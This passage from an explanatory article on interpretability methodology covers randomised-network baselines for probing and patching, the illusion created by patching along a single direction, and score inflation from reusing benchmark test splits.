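Some of these activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the 5 per cent level before correction for multiple tests. Such a correction would probably remove those weak correlations. But a simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance in cross-validation, on sentences it had not been trained on. This is probably because even a random network gives "wonderful" and "dreadful" different vectors. The average over a sentence then preserves some information about its words, and the probe learns which words go with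 which sentiment.

Patching has a simpler example. If two prompts differ in only one token, copying that token's vector from one run into the other before the first layer makes the second run identical to the first. Recovery is then exactly 1 in any network, trained or untrained, that gives different outputs for the two prompts.

The paper proposes comparing a result with those from randomised networks. For a layer sweep, the test could work like this:

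1. Choose the layer on the calibration split of the trained model and record its score on the test split.
2. Replace the weights with random ones and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer.
3. Do this for B random networks, and count the k networks that score at least as high as the trained model.
4. Calculate the p-value as (k + 1)/(B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the p-value can be as low as 1/21, or about 0.048. It needs no further correction for the number of layers because each network goes through the same layer-selection procedure. Testing all 32 layers separately with a Bonferroni correction would require at least 639 random networks.

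When the researchers applied their version of the test to probing, it removed some false discoveries and substantially reduced the effect sizes. The difficult cases are probes that do much better than chance but not much better than they would on a randomised network. Jeon and colleagues similarly found that random weights in EEG networks reproduced most of an intermediate stage's advantage.

Patching needs an extra check because a random network usually can't do the task. If the gap between the random network's clean and corrupted runs is close to zero, the researcher should compare raw changes in the logits as well, or randomise only some of the layers. Partial randomisation tests only whether the result depends on what those layers learned.

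Beating every random network shows that training matters. Several explanations may still fit the trained network equally well, and the paper treats this as the deeper problem. More prompts can't distinguish explanations that all predict the same results, so the researcher needs an intervention for which their predictions differ.

### A patch that opens a dormant pathway

Some researchers patch only one direction of an activation, often after searching for the direction with the largest effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a patch can change the answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

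A hypothetical model contains two internal numbers, a and b. The number a is 1 on Paris prompts and −1 on Rome prompts, but the later layers do not use it. The number b is 0 on both kinds of prompt, although a positive b would push the answer towards Paris. The model normally finds the city without using either number.

The clean state is therefore (1, 0) and the corrupted state is (−1, 0). Copying both numbers into the corrupted run changes a to 1 and leaves b at 0, so the answer stays the same.

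Now suppose the researcher patches only the diagonal direction, d = (1, 1)/√2. The clean state has a component of 1/√2 along d, and the corrupted state has −1/√2. The patch adds the difference, √2, in the direction d:

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

Now b is 1, and the model answers "Paris". The patch moved the difference between the cities from a, which has no effect on the answer, into b, which normally never changes. The researcher might conclude that the model represents the city along d, but the model normally uses neither a nor b to answer.

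A calibration split can't expose this error, because a and b behave the same way on new landmarks. A larger split could even make things worse by helping the search find the diagonal more accurately.

Patching both numbers together does expose this error. If a full patch has no effect but a patch along one direction within the same space has a large effect, the direction is suspect. The researcher can also remove the part of d that later layers ignore. In the example, this leaves only b, which is 0 in both runs, so the patch no longer has any effect. Third, the researcher can check whether the patched state resembles any state the model produces on ordinary prompts. In the example it does not, because b is never 1 on those prompts.

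Finding the ignored part is fairly easy inside an MLP, where one matrix determines how the hidden values reach the residual stream. It is harder in the residual stream itself, because many later components read from it.

Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in the two-name task and in factual recall. They also described a one-direction patch in the two-name task that did seem to reflect the model's normal computation, so the method is not always misleading. Their work may also help explain why Hase and colleagues found that successful edits were a poor guide to where a model recalls a fact, since a small change to the weights can create a similar new route.

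### A test split worn out by repeated use

Teams can together overuse a public test split even if each uses it only once. Suppose 20 teams test equally good methods on the same 150 pairs, and other researchers adopt the method with the highest score. If recovery has a standard deviation of 0.4 across pairs and the methods' errors are independent, the highest score will be too high by about 0.06 on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, it will be too high by about 0.02. The bias can grow if later teams use these results to design new methods and test them on the same pairs.

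*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (2025), by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, covers four tasks and five models. One part compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable. The benchmark has public data and a private test set for its leaderboard. Researchers can't see the private prompts, so they can't adjust a method to individual prompts or drop the ones on which it fails.

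Researchers who submit many versions can still learn about a private set from their scores. With 100 equally good submissions and 150 independent pairs, the best score would be too high by about 0.08 if the errors were independent, or 0.03 if they had a correlation of 0.9. Limiting submissions reduces this problem. The winner's score would be unbiased if the organisers used a second private set only once, for the final comparison.

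The private set evaluates methods on the benchmark's tasks, so it can't confirm a claim about layer 14 in a new task. A high rank also doesn't guarantee that a method will work well elsewhere. Makou and colleagues note that a version of EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate each edge's importance, had the benchmark's best average result for finding circuits. On their copying task, it recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the original accuracy in the four larger models. ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and checks the effect, recovered 79 to 99 per cent with the same number of edges.

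That comparison favours ACDC because it used the number of edges that ACDC determined. With two to five times as many edges, EAP-IG recovered at least half of the accuracy. Makou and colleagues suggest that EAP-IG does poorly with few edges because it ranks each edge separately, so the highest-ranked edges may not form a connected path. A researcher who used the leaderboard to choose a method for this task could have ended up with a circuit that barely worked.
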